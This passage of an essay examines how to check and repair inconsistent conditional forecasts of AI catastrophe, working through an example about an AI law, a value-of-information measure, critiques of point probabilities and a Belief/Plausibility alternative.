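| Forecast revised | With the law | Without it | Overall | Apparent effect of the law |
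|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9% | 10% | Cuts risk by 1 point |
| Overall risk | 8% | 9% | 8.7% | Cuts risk by 1 point |
| Risk without the law | 8% | 10.9% | 10% | Cuts risk by 2.9 points |
| Risk with the law | 12.3% | 9% | 10% | Raises risk by 3.3 points |
| Both branches, by the same amount | 9.3% | 10.3% | 10% | Cuts risk by 1 point |

The forecaster may have forgotten that thieves could steal dangerous models, which the law would prevent. In that case, only the 9% is too low. Or they may have forgotten that the law would drive developers to less careful countries, in which case only the 8% is too low. If they forgot a danger that the law doesn't affect, both are too low.

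The general formulas use c for P(C), g for the gap, and d for P(U|C) − P(U|not-C), which is −1 point here. Raising P(U|C) by one point raises the implied probability by only c points, so closing the gap through that forecast alone means changing it by −g/c. The same reasoning for the other branch gives −g/(1 − c). The difference between the branches therefore becomes:

- d − g/c = −1 + 1.3/0.3 = +3.3 points, if only P(U|C) changes
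- d + g/(1 − c) = −1 − 1.3/0.7 = −2.9 points, if only P(U|not-C) changes
- d = −1 point, if both change equally or only P(U) changes

Changing P(C) would also leave the difference alone, but it can't close the gap here, because 10% is higher than both branches.

The forecast for the less likely branch is the least reliable, because it has little weight in the total and would have to change a lot to close a gap. If the law had only a 2% chance of passing, a gap of 0.2 points could mean that P(U|C) is wrong by 10 points.

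### Checks for a published forecast

Before blaming the forecaster, a reader should find out whether the four numbers belong together. The arithmetic comes after that.

1. **Date.** If the conditional forecasts are months older than the unconditional one, news could explain the gap.
2. **People.** If different people answered each question, or the figures are averages, the gap may not belong to anyone. Individual answers settle this.
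3. **Wording.** The outcome needs the same definition and deadline in every question. The kind of judgement should match too. Someone who says how likely a catastrophe is overall, but how certain they are of it in each branch, will probably give branches that are too low.
4. **Total between the branches.** This check doesn't require P(C). The forecasting company behind FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes an unconditional forecast as a blend of the branches, and no blend of 8% and 9% makes 10%.
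5. **Gap against effect.** Multiply the claimed effect by the probability of the less likely branch. If the gap is smaller than the result, revising either branch alone can't reverse the effect. For the law, the limit is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 points, and the gap is more than four times that.
6. **Each repair.** Recalculate the effect under every repair and see whether the decision changes. If the law is worth its cost only when it cuts the risk by at least two points, just one of the repairs in the table supports it.

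The fifth check is hard to pass when the effect is small. Rounding every answer to a whole percentage point can create a gap of about one point in a coherent forecast, half from rounding the total and half from rounding the branches. To support a claimed effect of one point, forecasts therefore need at least one decimal place, and probably more care than most people give them.

These checks can also catch simple slips. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, imagines two people who disagree about extinction risk from AI. One puts the risk at one in a million, gives a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand after such an attack. These forecasts violate the lower bound, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the stated total. Hickman calls the change a tenfold update, but it is a thousandfold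 one. A tenfold update, to one in 100,000, would be coherent. The other person gives the attack an 80% chance and would raise the extinction risk only from 10% to 10.2%, which is also coherent. Correcting the error doesn't undermine Hickman's point that people update more on events they didn't expect.

### When the difference between branches survives

A comparison between two branches can be right even if both forecasts are wrong, as long as the same error affects both. The difference in points is still correct if the error adds the same number of points to each branch, and the ratio is still correct if the error multiplies each branch by the same factor. Scaling the law's branches up to match the 10% total gives 9.2% and 10.3%, a cut of 1.1 points.

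McCaslin and colleagues relied on ratios in this way when they diagrammed the concerned experts' views. Because the experts had answered different sets of questions, the researchers multiplied the group's average extinction risk of 17% by the average relative risk for each branch. This is reasonable if people who disagree about the level of risk still agree about how much a condition changes it. But the study's participants held very different views about which conditions mattered, which is some reason to doubt that agreement.

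The forecaster's answers to other questions can help a reader decide which forecasts to doubt. Suppose the same forecaster also gave conditional forecasts for several unrelated events, and these all imply a total near 8.7%. The stated 10% is then the outlier, and the reader can keep the one-point difference. If the other events imply 10%, the forecasts about the law are more likely to be wrong, and the difference deserves little trust.

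### Coherent forecasts and causal effects

Even if the four numbers are consistent, they don't show whether the law reduces risk. Suppose a serious AI incident has a 30% chance of happening, and legislators have an 80% chance of passing the law after an incident but only a 10% chance otherwise. Suppose also that the law would cut the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 20% after an incident, and from 4% to 3% without one. The coherent conditional forecasts of catastrophe are still 16% if the law passes and 6% if it doesn't, because the law passes mostly after an incident, when the risk is already higher.

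McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their conditional trees to be causal, and their interviewers did not ask which ones were. The relative risks therefore show what to watch for, but not necessarily what to do. For the same reason, a forecaster can revise the 8% to 12.3% without thinking the law is harmful.

### Discarding or repairing inconsistent forecasts

Some people would discard an inconsistent set of forecasts altogether. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* supports their view, though it criticizes all probabilities of AI catastrophe, coherent or not. It argues that internal coherence is the only constraint on such a probability, because no observation short of the catastrophe could correct it. If that is right, inconsistent forecasts fail the only test available.

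Failing the test shows only that either the 10% or the 8.7% is off by at least 0.65 points. An error of that size is enough to undermine a claimed effect of one point. But it hardly matters to a reader who wants to know whether the forecaster puts the risk nearer 10% or 0.1%, so that reader can still use the forecast.

Others would repair the numbers, since anyone who has to make a decision needs a single consistent set. Projection guarantees a better total score, but it uses no information about the law. If it keeps P(C) and P(U) fixed and minimises the squared changes to the branches, the result is a cut of 1.9 points, almost twice the forecaster's own figure. The increase comes entirely from the rule for sharing out the gap. An analyst who repairs a forecast this way should also publish the range of effects under the other repairs. If the forecaster is available, asking them is better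 still.

### Gaps as a sign of learning

A gap can also show that a question made the forecaster think. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* (Hickman and Agrawal, 2025) describes an expert who starts with a P(U) of about 10%, without much thought. The expert then considers a related event, estimates its probability and the two conditional forecasts, and finds that these imply a P(U) of 13%. Hickman and Agrawal think the exercise has clarified what the expert believes. The expert can repeat it for other events, then compare the resulting diagram with someone else's to find where they disagree.

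It is plausible that answering the conditional questions changes an expert's mind. The superforecasters who raised their estimates of extinction after working through 16 scenarios may be examples. But this can explain a gap only if the unconditional question came first. Researchers can check for it by asking for P(U) again at the end of the survey. An expert who moves from 10% to the 13% implied by their conditional forecasts has changed their mind, while one who still says 10% is inconsistent.

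Hickman and Agrawal build their interpretation into a measure of how much a question matters, called value of information. The measure starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probabilities p and q:

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the improvement in the logarithmic score that someone who believes p expects from reporting p instead of q. The value of information averages it over the two branches:

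value = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × KL(P(U|not-C), P(U))

If the forecasts are coherent, this is how much the forecaster's score for U should improve, on average, from learning whether the condition happened. Hickman and Agrawal deliberately don't require coherence. They reason that if considering a condition changed someone's mind about the outcome, the condition must be quite informative.

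The effect of a gap on the formula is exact. Write m for the implied probability. Each logarithm of p/q splits into the logarithm of p/m plus the logarithm of m/q, and the branches average to m, so

value = (the same formula with m in place of P(U)) + KL(m, P(U))

This is a case of the compensation identity, which Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, uses to analyse how conditioning makes random draws depend on one another. The last term is never negative, so a gap in either direction raises the value above what the implied total would give. For the AI law, in thousandths of a bit:

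| Forecasts used | Value of information |
|---|---|
| As stated | 1.60 |
| Overall risk changed to 8.7% | 0.19 |
| Both branches raised by 1.3 points | 0.17 |
| Only the risk without the law raised | 1.43 |
| Only the risk with the law raised | 1.81 |

The stated forecasts make the law look about eight times as informative as it would with a total of 8.7%. This may exaggerate the law's importance, depending on which forecasts need correcting. If only one of the conditional forecasts was wrong, the law does matter a lot to the forecaster, and 1.60 is close to the right value.

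The formula can also give a positive score to a condition that makes no difference. If the forecaster had said 9% with the law, 9% without it and 10% overall, the law would score 0.83, more than four times its value in the second row. Random noise also raises the score, since errors in either direction add to it. In Hickman and Agrawal's example, the move from 10% to 13% contributes 6.7 thousandths of a bit whatever the branches are.

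The last term measures what the expert who moves to 13% gains immediately, just by thinking. Only the other term measures what they would gain by waiting to see whether the event happens. A researcher choosing which events to monitor should therefore use the version with the implied total. A researcher looking for questions that make experts think could use the last term, preferably after checking that the change of mind lasted.

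The Forecasting Research Institute's software package for these calculations, *voivod*, has separate functions for surveys that collect three of the numbers and surveys that collect all four. With only three, it has to calculate P(U|not-C), and for the AI law that would select the repair with the 2.9-point cut without alerting the user. Hickman and Agrawal's published code follows the package but uses base-10 logarithms and labels the results as bits, so the values are about 3.3 times too small, though this doesn't affect rankings.

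Hickman and Agrawal tried the measure at a 2023 forecasting conference. Half the participants wrote questions that might bear on a harder one, such as what share of married couples in 2050 will be same-sex. The other half judged those questions by forecasting. Questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than people's questions. Without the individual forecasts, it isn't clear how much of that advantage came from inconsistency between conditional and unconditional forecasts.

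### The case against point probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using these numbers in policy even if they are coherent. Governments that restrict people's freedom have to justify it to them, and Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** Insurers can count accidents among similar drivers. Extinct animals and the industrial revolution are too unlike AI to show how likely people are to lose control of it.
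- **Theory.** Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, and calculate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model for AI.
- **A forecaster's record.** Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction, and ordinary scores barely penalise people who exaggerate very small risks.

They support the last claim with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never forecasts below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, reliably showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

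Much of that difficulty comes from giving the forecasters different events. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score if both answered the same questions, and about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But such a test could use only rare events that people can observe, so it would not resolve their doubt about whether the skill carries over to forecasting AI extinction.

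Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that forecasts vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of AI experts put extinction risk from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasts are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the forecasts might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

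These objections don't apply equally to all four numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of well-defined milestones, which would cover P(C) for many conditions. P(U|C) has every problem that P(U) has, and it is also fragile if the condition is unlikely.

They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risks and help even if the risk is negligible, rather than rely on extinction forecasts. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One commenter replied that the risk could also be high, so the policies should work in that case too, and that nobody can be confident restrictions would backfire. That reply seems right. Anyone who says a restriction would increase the risk is comparing the risk with and without it, which is a conditional judgement without the numbers. Hickman similarly asks how much the risk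 would increase and over what range of risk estimates the preferred policies would still work.

Hickman also argues that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible", and that changes in a forecast are informative. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus's forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while news articles contradicted one another. This is only one well-chosen case, and because the question resolved within months, it supports publishing probabilities for conditions more than for extinction.

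Another commenter argued that a low unconditional forecast, P(U), can depend on the same policies that someone cites it to oppose. For example, if people would certainly deflect any large asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid is close to zero, but that is no reason to stop preparing to deflect one. Conditional forecasts at least separate the futures with a policy from those without it.

### Belief and plausibility

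Cosmos Institute would replace P(doom) with claims that experiments can refute, such as whether a particular kind of training makes models deceptive. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) would still ask how probable a catastrophe is, but says policymakers should also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

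Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. Judging only by the sides you have seen, you might put the probability at 1/3. The difference between Belief and Plausibility represents your ignorance.

A single probability doesn't show how much of the forecaster's judgment is ignorance. In Lohn's scheme, a forecaster divides 100% between evidence for (Belief), evidence against and ignorance, and the probability is Belief divided by the sum of Belief and evidence against. A 25% forecast could mean 25% for and 75% against, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence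 against it and how much they don't know.

The approach would also change what counts as inconsistent, because Beliefs in separate parts of an event can add up to less than the Belief in the whole. The forecasts about the AI law give 2.4% for catastrophe with the law and 6.3% for catastrophe without it, a total of 8.7%. If these are Beliefs, they are compatible with a Belief of 10% in catastrophe overall, because some evidence may point to a catastrophe without indicating whether the law will pass. It would still be a contradiction for the parts to add up to more than the whole.

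Combining several experts' answers is harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming and that the rules sometimes produce paradoxes. Belief and Plausibility estimates may also be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had much less practice giving them.
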